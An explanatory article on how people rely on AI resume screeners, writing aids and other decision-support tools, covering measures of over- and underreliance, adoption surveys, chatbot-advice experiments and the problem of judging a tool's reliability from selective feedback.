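# Human reliance on AI resume screeners, writing aids and other decision-support tools of unknown reliability

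## What does it mean to rely on an AI tool, and when is reliance appropriate?

A decision-support tool is software that gives a person advice, a score, a ranking or a draft, while the person formally keeps the decision. Clinicians use such tools for diagnosis, some judges use them when setting bail, recruiters use them to sort job applications, and many people use them to write. Users usually know what the tool is for, but they often don't know its reliability, meaning how often and how consistently it gives correct output on their own cases.

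Research on reliance began before current AI systems, when psychologists and engineers studied why operators of autopilots and industrial controllers sometimes left a faulty machine in charge and sometimes switched off a good one. Experiments on advice from AI systems became common around 2020. Much of this research measured how far people trusted the advice or how often they followed it, whether or not it was right. A smaller and newer body of work examines whether people achieve appropriate reliance, which means following the tool when it is right and their own judgment when it is wrong. This is difficult because the user has to work out, case by case, which answer to believe.

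### Resume screeners and writing aids

A resume screener scores, ranks or filters job applications before or alongside human review. A typical screener extracts the text from the uploaded file and sorts it into fields such as employers, dates, degrees and skills. It then compares this profile with the job's requirements and computes a score. Simple screeners count keywords. Others use a statistical model fitted to earlier hiring decisions, or prompt a large language model to grade the resume against the job description. The screener ranks applicants by score, and applications below a cut-off sometimes go no further. A recruiter then reads the list, usually from the top, and decides whom to call.

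The recruiter's step makes this a human-in-the-loop arrangement, meaning a person reviews or can change the tool's output before it takes effect. How much she reviews depends on where she stops reading. If 400 people apply and she reads the top 40 resumes, she has followed the screener's ranking for the other 360 applicants without opening their resumes. Early mistakes also affect later steps. If the parser misreads a two-column layout and omits a job, the screener scores the applicant as though they had a gap in their career.

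A writing aid corrects, completes, rewrites or drafts text that a person then uses as their own. A correction tool proposes changes to a sentence the writer has already written, and the writer accepts or rejects them. A completion tool proposes the next words while the writer is typing. A drafting tool produces a whole letter or report from a short instruction. The more of the text a tool writes, the less the writer has of their own to compare with its output.

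### Adoption, trust and reliance

Adoption is an individual's or organisation's decision to start using a tool. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose by it. Reliance is the behaviour of letting a tool's output determine one's decision or text in a particular case.

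Trust and reliance do not always go together. An employer can adopt a screener that its recruiters distrust, and a recruiter with only one free afternoon can follow a ranking she doubts. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a bank adviser. A client may distrust the adviser but still conclude that the advice is the best option available, or may trust the adviser in general but turn down one recommendation. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance, as Lee and See point out, and so does the effort of using the tool.

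Trust questionnaires are a poor guide to whether people rely on a tool in the right cases. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, notes that people can report high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them.

Lee and See use three terms to describe how well trust matches a tool's abilities. Trust is calibrated when its level fits what the automation can do. It has good resolution when differences in capability produce corresponding differences in trust. It has functional specificity when a person trusts the parts of a system separately, as a recruiter might trust a screener to extract employment dates but not to assess leadership.

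Choosing a tool is also different from deciding whether to follow one of its outputs. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to play admissions officers and forecast how well real MBA students had done. Some participants first saw a statistical model make 15 forecasts, some made 15 forecasts themselves, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus. The choice covered all ten remaining students, so nobody could accept the model's forecast for one student and reject it for the next. A recruiter's employer, by contrast, has usually chosen the tool already, and she decides resume by resume whether to follow it. Results about choosing a tool are therefore weak evidence about following its individual outputs, and vice versa.

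### Overreliance, underreliance and related terms

Overreliance is following a tool's output when it is wrong. Underreliance is rejecting it when it is right and one's own judgement is wrong. Both ideas go back to a 1997 article by Parasuraman and Riley, which distinguished the "misuse" of automation from its "disuse". *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) explained misuse as relying on automation too much and disuse as using it too little. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost part of their benefit.

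Automation bias is a user's general tendency to favour an automated system's output over other evidence, whereas overreliance occurs in a particular case. The term "automation bias" came out of 1990s research on pilots and cockpit automation.

Dietvorst and colleagues coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a better algorithm, and they identified one cause. In all four studies that varied what participants saw, people who had watched the algorithm make forecasts, and therefore errors, were less likely to choose it. In three of them, this held even among people who had seen the algorithm outperform the human.

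The opposite finding is called algorithm appreciation, after the 2019 paper *Algorithm Appreciation* by Logg, Minson and Moore. Across several experiments, lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The tasks included making estimates about a picture and forecasting which songs would become popular.

The findings on algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation conflict less than their names suggest. The aversion studies mostly compared a model's forecasts with the participant's own. Logg and colleagues mainly compared advice from an algorithm with advice from people, and the preference for algorithms weakened when participants chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It was also weaker among experienced forecasters. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had not yet seen the model perform had more confidence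 in it than in themselves. Neither term describes a fixed trait, because people's reliance on an algorithm depends on what they are comparing it with and whether they have seen it make mistakes.

### How researchers measure reliance

In the usual experiment, a participant gives an answer, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a version of it.

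Several common measures of reliance do not depend on whether the advice was right. The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the advice. The switch fraction is the share of cases in which people change their first answer after seeing the advice. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advised figure as a share of the initial gap. Someone who starts at 40, sees 60 and ends at 50 has a weight of one half.

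To judge whether reliance was appropriate, researchers need to know which answers were correct. Each of the three answers can be right or wrong, so there are eight possible outcomes. Raees and Papangelis describe how competing approaches classify these outcomes, and the table compares two of those approaches. The older one uses only the advice and the final answer.

| Own answer | Advice | Final answer | Older approach | Schemmer and colleagues |
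|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | overreliance | not counted |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate | not counted |
| wrong | right | wrong | underreliance | underreliance |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate | correct reliance on the AI |
| right | wrong | wrong | overreliance | overreliance |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate | correct self-reliance |
| right | right | wrong | underreliance | not counted |
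| right | right | right | appropriate | not counted |

The top row shows the disagreement best. A recruiter wrongly rejects an applicant, the screener gives the same wrong output, and she stands by her decision. The older approach counts this as overreliance, although she would have made the mistake anyway. Schemmer and colleagues leave out every case in which the advice only confirms the first answer, since nobody can observe there whom the person relied on. From the four remaining outcomes they build two ratios:

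- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases in which one's own answer was wrong and the advice was right, the share in which one changed to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases in which one's own answer was right and the advice was wrong, the share in which one kept the right answer.

A person who always follows the advice scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, and a person who never follows it scores the reverse. Only someone who can always tell good advice from bad scores 100% on both. A person who follows the advice in 30% of disagreements, without knowing when it is right, will score about 30% on relative AI reliance and 70% on relative self-reliance. These scores add up to about 100%, so only a sum clearly above 100% shows that people have some ability to tell good advice from bad.

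Schemmer and colleagues tested the ratios in an experiment where participants sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake, with advice selected to be wrong half the time. In the group that received advice without explanations, relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance was 72%. The researchers took the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But the two ratios sum to barely more than 100%, so people who were simply reluctant to change their minds, whether the advice was right or wrong, would have produced almost the same figures.

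The three-step design has a more practical limit. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) points out that in many real decisions, nobody forms an independent judgement before the AI recommendation appears. A recruiter who sees the score beside the applicant's name has no first answer on record, so nobody can calculate either ratio. Asking her for a first answer may also change her behaviour, because people tend to anchor on what they have already said.

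Writing aids fit the scheme even less well. A draft can have sound facts and a weak argument, and a writer may keep its structure while replacing half its sentences. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that measures based on accepting or rejecting a single answer don't work for this kind of output. It proposes measuring how much of the output survives, for example by edit distance, a count of the changes that turn one text into another. This measures how much the writer relied on the tool but not whether that reliance was wise, since the distance is zero whether the writer leaves a flawless paragraph or an invented quotation unchanged.

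For open-ended tasks, Ibrahim and colleagues would therefore judge reliance by its outcome, and call it overreliance when a person relied on the model and did not get the result they wanted. This definition has its own weakness, because a cover letter with a made-up qualification may well get the applicant an interview, and the applicant's reliance on the tool would then count as appropriate.

### An example with 100 resumes

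Suppose a recruiter must say yes or no to each of 100 resumes. A decision is correct if it is a yes to someone who would do the job well or a no to someone who wouldn't. The recruiter alone judges 70 resumes correctly, and the AI screener judges 80 correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 56 resumes (70% of 80), only the recruiter is right on 14, only the screener is right on 24, and both are wrong on 6.

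| | Screener right | Screener wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Recruiter right** | 56 | 14 |
| **Recruiter wrong** | 24 | 6 |

She gets 80 right if she always follows the screener and 70 if she never does. If she could tell who was right in every disagreement, she would get 94, missing only the 6 resumes on which both are wrong. Both ratios apply to the 38 disagreements. Relative AI reliance is the share of her answers she corrects in the 24 where the screener is right, and relative self-reliance is the share she keeps in the 14 where she is right. With the hotel-review experiment's ratios of 30% and 72%, she would get about 73 right, which is better than working alone but clearly worse than always following the screener.

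Mixing her own answers with the screener's does not help by itself. If the recruiter accepts the screener's answer in a random half of their disagreements, she can expect 75 correct decisions, and no other randomly chosen share raises that expectation above 80. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that, in yes/no decisions with AI recommendations, a person who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones cannot expect to beat a tool that is better than chance. They also show that overriding the tool too often rules out any improvement on it, however skilled the person is. This screener gets 20 of its 100 outputs wrong. If the recruiter overrides 41 of the 100, she can correct at most 20 errors and must spoil at least 21 correct outputs, which leaves her with 79 correct decisions or fewer.

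To beat the screener, she needs some ability to spot its mistakes, but not a perfect one. If she accepts 20 of the 24 useful corrections and holds firm on 7 of the 14 resumes where she was right and the screener was wrong, she gets 83 right. Schemmer and colleagues use the term "appropriate reliance" only for results like this, where the person and the tool together do better than either does alone. Their own participants did not meet this demanding standard.

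The result in this example depends on the assumption of independence. A model fitted to recruiters' past decisions may well repeat their mistakes. In the extreme case, the screener is right on every resume that the recruiter gets right, plus ten more. Its accuracy is still 80, but she can't correct any of its mistakes, so even perfect discrimination gives 80. How much a human reviewer can contribute depends on whether she and the tool make different mistakes, which can't be determined from the tool's accuracy alone.

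Often the reviewer cannot spot the tool's mistakes because they follow no visible pattern. Schemmer and colleagues give a simple rule for this situation, which is to always follow the tool if it is better than the reviewer on average and never follow it if it is worse. But the reviewer has to know which is true. If the same screener were right on 60 resumes instead of 80, always following it would give 60 correct decisions and never following it would still give 70, so never following it would become the better policy. The recruiter would see 46 disagreements instead of 38, but she could not tell from any single score which screener she had. She needs to know both the screener's accuracy on her own applicants and her own accuracy. She seldom knows either, because she sees how the people she hired turned out but hardly ever how the others would have done.

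## How widely are these tools used, and how far do people follow their advice?

Published estimates of how many employers use AI in hiring run from about a quarter to almost nine in ten. The evidence on writing aids is better, because large surveys ask workers and firms what they use AI for. Evidence on how far people follow a tool's output comes mainly from experiments in which researchers control when the advice is wrong, because usage figures don't measure this.

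### AI in hiring

The highest estimates come from companies that sell hiring software or from sources repeating someone else's figure. HireVue, which sells interviewing software, says seven in ten companies use AI in human resources and recruitment, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. The National Law Review repeats a 2025 World Economic Forum figure that about 88% of companies use AI to screen candidates. Pin, which also sells recruiting software, compared nine surveys from 2024 to 2026 and found estimates between 27% and 72%.

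Official figures for AI use of any kind are much lower. The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of firms every two weeks whether they use AI in any business function. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, and between 20% and 23% expected to be using it within six months. In the European Union, 20% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, ranging from 5% in Romania to 42% in Denmark, according to Eurostat data in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*.

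Part of the gap comes from how firms are counted. The Census Bureau's headline figure gives a plumber with three employees the same weight as a bank, and most firms are small. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from about 117,000 businesses, roughly 10% of those the Census Bureau had approached. They found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when each firm is weighted by the size of its workforce. Larger employers also used AI more in human resources in a 2026 survey by SHRM, the main US association of human resources staff. Pin reports that 60% of employers with at least 5,000 staff did so, against 33% of those with fewer than 100.

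The wording of the question matters about as much. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked businesses about AI used in "producing goods or services", then switched to "any of its business functions". The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) puts the share of businesses using AI at about 10% shortly before the change and about 18% after it. The gap is wider in a recruiting survey that Pin cites, where 69% of companies used AI in hiring "in some capacity" but only 18% used it "broadly". A company where one recruiter drafts job adverts with a chatbot could truthfully say it uses AI "in some capacity".

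Estimates also depend on who answers the survey. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, Allen (2026) compares the Census Bureau's 18% adoption rate among firms with a survey of individuals, in which about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025. TechInformed reports that a third survey, of senior executives, implies that 78% of the labour force works at a firm that has adopted AI. Executives may know of a licence that few employees use, and managers may be unaware of a chatbot that their employees use.

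The Census data give a rough upper limit on the share of firms that use AI in hiring. Among firms that used AI, 52% used it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in IT. Those were the three most common functions, so at most 41% of AI-using firms, or about 7% of all firms, used it in human resources. But large employers receive far more applications than small ones, so the share of applicants screened by AI must be higher than the share of firms that screen with it. Workday, whose software many large employers use for hiring, processed almost a million applications a day in 2024, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*.

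Even those applications did not all pass through an AI screener. The city of Baltimore uses Workday but has not switched on its AI resume screening, and the surrounding county does not use Workday's recruitment module at all. A survey may count an employer as "using AI in hiring" whether it has only bought a hiring platform, turned on the platform's scores, let recruiters sort by score, or let the software reject people below a cut-off.

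The adoption figures therefore don't show how many employers reject applicants without a person looking at their applications. Workday told ITPro that its tools "don't make hiring decisions" and that its customers keep full control. Derek Mobley, who is suing the company for discrimination, says he received some rejections within minutes or hours of applying, and he infers that software made the decision. Both accounts could be true, because an employer with full control of a cut-off can choose to have nobody read the applications below it.

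### AI in writing

Writing is the most common use of generative AI at work in the Census data. Bonney and colleagues found that, among firms whose workers used generative AI, 85% reported using it for writing or editing, 50% for searching for information and 47% for analysing documents. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also reports that workers use AI in their tasks at 23% of firms, or 41% weighted by employment, which is higher than the share of firms that use AI in a business function. Some employees use these tools before their firm formally adopts them.

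OpenAI studied usage records from organisations that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise, its version for businesses, and found that more than half of active users did documentation or technical writing with it at least once in a week, TechInformed reports. The figure doesn't show how many workers have a writing aid, because it covers only people whose employers already pay for one.

Counting AI-written text directly would avoid the problems of surveys, but nobody can reliably tell whether a single text is AI-written. *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024) cites a review of 56 studies in which people identified AI-generated text correctly only 52% of the time, little better than chance. Software detectors do better in some tests, but light paraphrasing defeats them, and they have labelled passages of the Bible as machine-written.

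### Do people decide better with AI than alone?

The broadest evidence comes from a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pools the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and people working with the AI.

People working with AI did better than people alone, but worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. These differences are given as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in units of the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, a medium to large effect, but 0.23 lower than the better of the person and the AI. In most of these experiments, an organisation that cared only about the measured outcome would have done better to leave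 the task to either the person or the AI alone.

The average combines two very different results. The combination beat both people and the AI, by 0.46, when people alone outperformed the AI, but it fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI outperformed people. If people averaged their own judgement with the AI's, the combination would perform between the two in both situations, so averaging can explain the losses but not the gains.

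Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the contrast with two tasks from one earlier experiment, which used the same interface and equally accurate AI for both.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If the person and the AI err independently, at least one of them is right on about 88% of the hotel reviews and 95% of the bird images, so someone who always knew which to believe would reach those scores. People came close on the bird images but fell well short on the reviews, where they scored below the AI they were consulting. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong, but the pooled experiments did not test this hypothesis.

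The type of task also mattered. The combination scored 0.27 below the better of the two when people chose among fixed options, as a recruiter does when accepting or rejecting an applicant, but 0.19 above it when they created something, such as a text or an image. The second result rests on only 34 of the 370 measured effects and is not statistically significant on its own, but the difference between the two kinds of task is. That difference gives some reason to expect more from writing aids than from tools that recommend a decision.

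These results have some limitations. The factors that the researchers examined explain only part of the large variation among the experiments. The searches ended in mid-2023, so few of the experiments can have involved the kind of conversational AI now in common use. The meta-analysis also compares performance but doesn't report how often people followed wrong advice, which newer experiments measure more directly.

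### What people do when a chatbot is wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles from an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly and a right one that takes some thought. In the best-known item from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

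Some participants worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot built into the survey, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give, at random, the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short justification each time.

In the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, those who had the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it, they followed its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong. People working alone solved 46% of the puzzles, while people with the chatbot solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77 points out of 100, compared with 65 for those working alone), although the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

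Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with so little scrutiny that it replaces their own reasoning. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people hand a defined step to a tool such as a calculator but keep thinking about the problem.

The 80% figure overstates the harm. It covers only the puzzles on which people chose to consult the chatbot, which may well have been the ones they found hardest. The chatbot's wrong answer was also the one that many people would have given unaided, and a participant who would have said "ten cents" anyway was not harmed by hearing it from the chatbot. The fall in correct answers from 46% to 32% is a better estimate of the harm from wrong advice, and it is still large.

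In the second experiment, with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, with 450 people, some earned a small bonus for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. The table compares people's accuracy with and without the chatbot. The chatbot's answers were right about half the time throughout. The combined figure for the first experiment is the average of its two results above.

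| Condition | Person alone | Person with chatbot | Wrong advice followed when consulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 46% | 51% | 80% |
| Second, no time limit | 47% | 52% | 75% |
| Second, 30 seconds | 33% | 39% | 72% |
| Third, no bonus or feedback | 42% | 50% | 80% |
| Third, bonus and feedback | 64% | 63% | 58% |

On average, access to a chatbot that was wrong half the time helped most groups slightly. The group that earned bonuses and received feedback did no better with the chatbot than without it, even though they rejected wrong advice far more often than the others. They could solve 64% of the puzzles themselves, so a chatbot that was right only half the time could correct fewer of their answers and spoil more. The figures for people working alone in the second and third experiments come from a single puzzle per participant, so differences of a few points there mean little.

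This group also departs from the pattern in the meta-analysis, where people and AI together did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI. One likely reason is that the researchers had chosen chatbot errors that people also tend to make, so the chatbot's errors were not independent of people's own.

### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

A person who doesn't know an answer can also decline to give one. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how AI advice affects people's willingness to do so. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always reply that they didn't know. The researchers picked details that rarely appear in online text, and used a language model that got almost all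 of them wrong.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In a replication where all the advice was wrong, the figures were 44% and 3%. A later experiment also recorded accuracy and confidence. People alone answered 28% of the questions correctly and rated their confidence at 30 out of 100. With AI available, they answered 10% correctly and rated their confidence at 76. The fall in accuracy is too large to come only from people who would otherwise have said "I don't know", so some people must have given up answers that they would have got right.

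When people earned ten cents for a correct answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one, they asked for advice somewhat less often. Their share of correct answers with AI rose from 10% to 17%, still below the 33% that people achieved alone under the same payments.

The final experiment displayed the AI's advice automatically, as search engines and many writing aids now do. Although participants hadn't sought the advice, it made them less likely to answer "I don't know". With no money at stake, they gave that answer 35% of the time without AI and 1% of the time when the AI's answer was already on the screen.

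Expecting a chatbot to be right about films is a reasonable guess from past experience. Chatbots answer many ordinary questions about films correctly, and several leading models often answered most of the questions in this study correctly when the researchers tried them. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that deferring to the AI cannot have been sensible delegation here, because its advice was nearly always wrong, but the participants had no way to know that, and the experimenters had selected the questions to defeat their expectation. The participants' confidence is harder to defend, because they had seen no evidence about the tool's accuracy on such obscure details, yet were more than twice as sure of their answers as people relying on memory.

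Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, paid participants according to the outcomes of decisions that also affected other people. Merely knowing that advice came from an AI led participants to rely on it too much, even when it contradicted the contextual information they had and their own assessment. This often cost them money and harmed third parties. Similarly, when a recruiter follows a wrong score, much of the harm falls on the applicant.

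### Why people follow wrong advice

One explanation is that copying an answer takes less effort than working one out. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who said they enjoyed demanding thinking consulted the chatbot less often and did better when it was wrong. As this explanation also predicts, people with money at stake asked for advice less often in the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues where they could choose whether to ask. They asked on 4.5 to 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 to 5.4 for the others.

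People limited to 30 seconds per puzzle consulted the chatbot slightly less than those without that limit, on 50% of puzzles against 54%, and followed its wrong answers about as often. This fits less well with the idea that people use a chatbot mainly to avoid thinking, since they should then have used it more under the time limit. But this is not a clean test, because typing a question and reading the reply used up some of the 30 seconds.

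Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one encounters, can make people more or less likely to follow a tool's advice, depending on which answer comes first. Fu and Hanaki describe a 2025 study of physicians by Yin and colleagues, in which diagnoses were best when the AI's advice arrived after the physician had made an initial diagnosis, and worst when there was no AI advice. This fits the idea that people who see the AI's answer first don't fully develop their own.

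Two experiments already described also suggest that people follow wrong advice less often when they have first recorded their own answer. In the hotel-review study by Schemmer and colleagues, people recorded an answer before seeing any advice, and they gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in only 28% of the relevant cases. Shaw and Nave's participants had not recorded an answer, and they followed 80% of the wrong advice they asked for. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first counts only people who were initially right, while the second includes people who had no idea or already had the same wrong answer in mind. Anchoring probably accounts for some of the gap, but neither experiment can show how much.

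In an experiment by Fu and Hanaki, students estimated how much of a news article a human had written, saw an estimate from GPT-4 or from other people, and then revised their own. Students were more likely to take the advice into account when it was further from their first estimate, but those who did moved a smaller share of the distance toward it.

Low self-confidence is a third possible explanation. People were very unsure about the film questions and asked for advice on almost all of them, while they were fairly confident about the puzzles and asked for advice on about half. But the two tasks differ in other ways. More thought can solve a puzzle, but it can't recover a film detail that someone never noticed. Comparisons within a single experiment give mixed results. In Shaw and Nave's first study, people who scored lower on a short intelligence test followed wrong advice more often, but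 in the second study the scores made no clear difference. Klingbeil and colleagues found people following AI advice that contradicted an assessment they had already made, so having a view of one's own is not always enough to resist the advice.

Stated trust in AI was a more consistent predictor. In Shaw and Nave's first two experiments, people who reported more trust consulted the chatbot more often and were more likely to follow its answers. But they filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so their reported trust may have been partly a result of having accepted the chatbot's answers.

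Both Shaw and Nave and Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that language models' errors are persuasive because the models write fluently and sound sure of themselves whether or not they are right. People mention this explanation most often, but it has the least evidence behind it. Neither team varied the wording. Every wrong answer in Shaw and Nave's experiments came in the same confident style, so it is unknown how many people would have followed a hesitant one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research on treating AI as human, also notes that Shaw and Nave did not test whether human-like cues cause the behaviour. Vaccaro and colleagues examined experiments that displayed the AI's confidence or an explanation, and found that neither made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. That finding is about performance, so it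 leaves open whether confident prose makes people more likely to comply.

### When people follow too little instead

These findings seem to contradict those on algorithm aversion, but several differences between the experiments account for much of the conflict.

Seeing a tool make mistakes is the best-established cause of aversion to it, but most participants in the chatbot experiments never learned that the advice was wrong. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, one group received bonuses and feedback on whether their answers were right, and they did not reject the chatbot's advice altogether. They rejected its wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the group without bonuses and feedback, and followed its right answers slightly more often than that group did. Unlike the participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' study, they could decide case by case, which gave them less reason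 to abandon the chatbot after one error. People can also check the answers to the puzzles by working them through, which makes it much easier to be selective than when forecasting how a student or employee will perform.

Most decision-support tools give users control over the final answer, which makes people more willing to use an algorithm. Dietvorst and colleagues (2018) showed that people accept an imperfect algorithm more readily if they can adjust its output slightly. However, Fu and Hanaki cite work by Tse and colleagues (2024) in which giving people more say over the final decision led them to rely too heavily on an algorithm that performed poorly.

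Castelo and colleagues (2019) found that people resist algorithms more in tasks they regard as subjective than in those they regard as objective. Puzzles and film details have one right answer, but whether an applicant would make a good colleague looks more like a matter of taste. A recruiter might therefore resist a score for "team fit" and accept one for years of experience, even if both came from the same software.

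Expertise tends to lower reliance. Fu and Hanaki cite several studies in which experts gave algorithms less weight than non-experts did. Nearly all the high rates of following wrong advice described here come from students or online volunteers doing unfamiliar tasks, so experienced professionals may behave differently.

Reliance on AI advice also depends on who else is giving advice. Fu and Hanaki's students gave more weight to advice from GPT-4 than to advice from other students. They relied on GPT-4 more than on linguists in the first round of the experiment, but less in the later round. The researchers attribute this reversal to changing beliefs about how well AI can detect AI-written text. If they are right, results on how far people follow a chatbot may date quickly, because they partly reflect what the public believed about chatbots at the time.

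## Why is it hard for users to tell whether a tool is reliable?

Like most participants in the chatbot experiments, users of real tools often never learn whether the advice they followed was right. Economists call a product a credence good when buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it. Car repairs are a common example. Biermann, Horton and Walter argued in *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good* (2022) that advice from algorithms also has traits of one.

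### Learning about a tool by using it

Their evidence comes from a guessing game, which Biermann and colleagues describe more fully in *Advised by an Algorithm* (2025). Participants had a minute to guess how many dots were in an image, which contained between 942 and 3,084, too many to count. They then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their guess. The algorithm counted the dots in three small areas near the edges and scaled up the average to the whole image. Because the dots clustered in the middle, its estimates were far too low.

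All participants played 16 rounds. One group saw only the algorithm's estimates, and most of its members could not judge how good the algorithm was. Biermann and colleagues now give that result little weight because it depends heavily on the task, and they rely more on comparisons between the groups. A second group also saw an explanation of the method, with the sampled areas drawn on the image. They followed the algorithm less, but their guesses did not improve and may have got worse. They apparently realised that the algorithm was undercounting but had no better estimate. A third group learned the true number after each round, followed the algorithm less and guessed better. A fourth group received both the explanation and the true numbers, and did about as well as the first group.

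The third group's improvement suggests that people need to see outcomes to judge a tool. But the true number from one round is also a good starting point for the next guess, so participants may have improved by learning roughly how many dots to expect, without learning anything about the algorithm. Following the algorithm was also reasonable, because its estimates were more accurate than the guesses of the group without help in 14 of the 16 rounds.

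Feedback does not always correct people's view of a tool. Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026) sold participants stock forecasts from algorithms, financial experts and other participants. People paid most for the algorithms' forecasts, which were no better than the others. Participants still overpaid in a second experiment, which gave them detailed feedback on how good the forecasts were and whether they had been worth the price.

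### Selective feedback

An employer gets much less information than the participants who learned the true number of dots, because it never learns how rejected applicants would have performed. This is selective feedback, which *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) calls the selective labels problem.

Suppose 500 people apply for jobs, a screener passes 100 of them, and the employer hires all 100. Sixty do well. The table shows two applicant pools that would both produce this result.

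| | Weak pool | Strong pool |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 applicants who would do well | 100 (20%) | 300 (60%) |
| The 100 hired who do well | 60 (60%) | 60 (60%) |
| The 400 rejected who would have done well | 40 (10%) | 240 (60%) |

The employer sees the same 60 good hires whether the screener helped or not. The screener tripled the success rate in the weak pool but did no better than random selection in the strong one. If 80% of the applicants would have done well, it did worse than random selection.

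An employer can't tell whether a resume screener is reliable just by comparing high and low scorers among the people it hired. As *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* points out, people who make hiring decisions often know things that no dataset records, such as how an interview went. A low scorer who was hired anyway probably impressed someone in person. If such hires do well, the screener looks useless, even though it may have been right about most of the low scorers who were rejected.

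Researchers with enough data can partly fill the gap. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested resume-screening algorithms on applications to a large American firm for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. They could see who ended up with a job only among the applicants whom the firm had interviewed, so they approached the missing outcomes in three ways:

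- They looked only at interviewed applicants. Those with high algorithm scores were much more likely to end up with a job, while the recruiters' own preferences had almost no relationship to the outcome.
- They estimated how applicants without an interview would have done from the results of similar applicants who had one. This works only if recruiters did not choose people for reasons missing from the data.
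- They used the firm's random assignment of applicants to recruiters, some of whom were stricter than others. If recruiters could spot talent that the data missed, the applicants whom strict recruiters passed should have done better. They did not.

By the second method, about 32% of the applicants a conventional algorithm would have picked for interview would have been hired, compared with 10% of those the recruiters picked. Few employers have the data or the random assignment needed to repeat this analysis. Even in this study, success mostly meant that the applicant received and accepted an offer. Li and colleagues had data on job ratings and promotions for only a small subset of the people hired.

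Selective feedback also affects the screener itself, because an algorithm that learns only from the applicants it selects gets no data on whether it misjudged the others. Li and colleagues therefore built a second algorithm that favoured applicants whose prospects were more uncertain. They estimated that 27% of its picks would have ended up with a job, compared with 32% for the conventional algorithm. So an employer can obtain some of the missing information, but it may have to accept slightly worse picks in the meantime.

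People who use writing aids have a similar difficulty. A job applicant who sends an AI-drafted cover letter and hears nothing back doesn't know whether the letter was the reason, or whether one she wrote herself would have got her an interview.

### Small samples

Suppose a user can always find out whether an output is right. She checks 20 outputs chosen at random, and 17 are right. That is 85%, but a tool with a quite different accuracy could easily have produced the same result. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard way of putting a range around a percentage, runs from about 64% to 95%.

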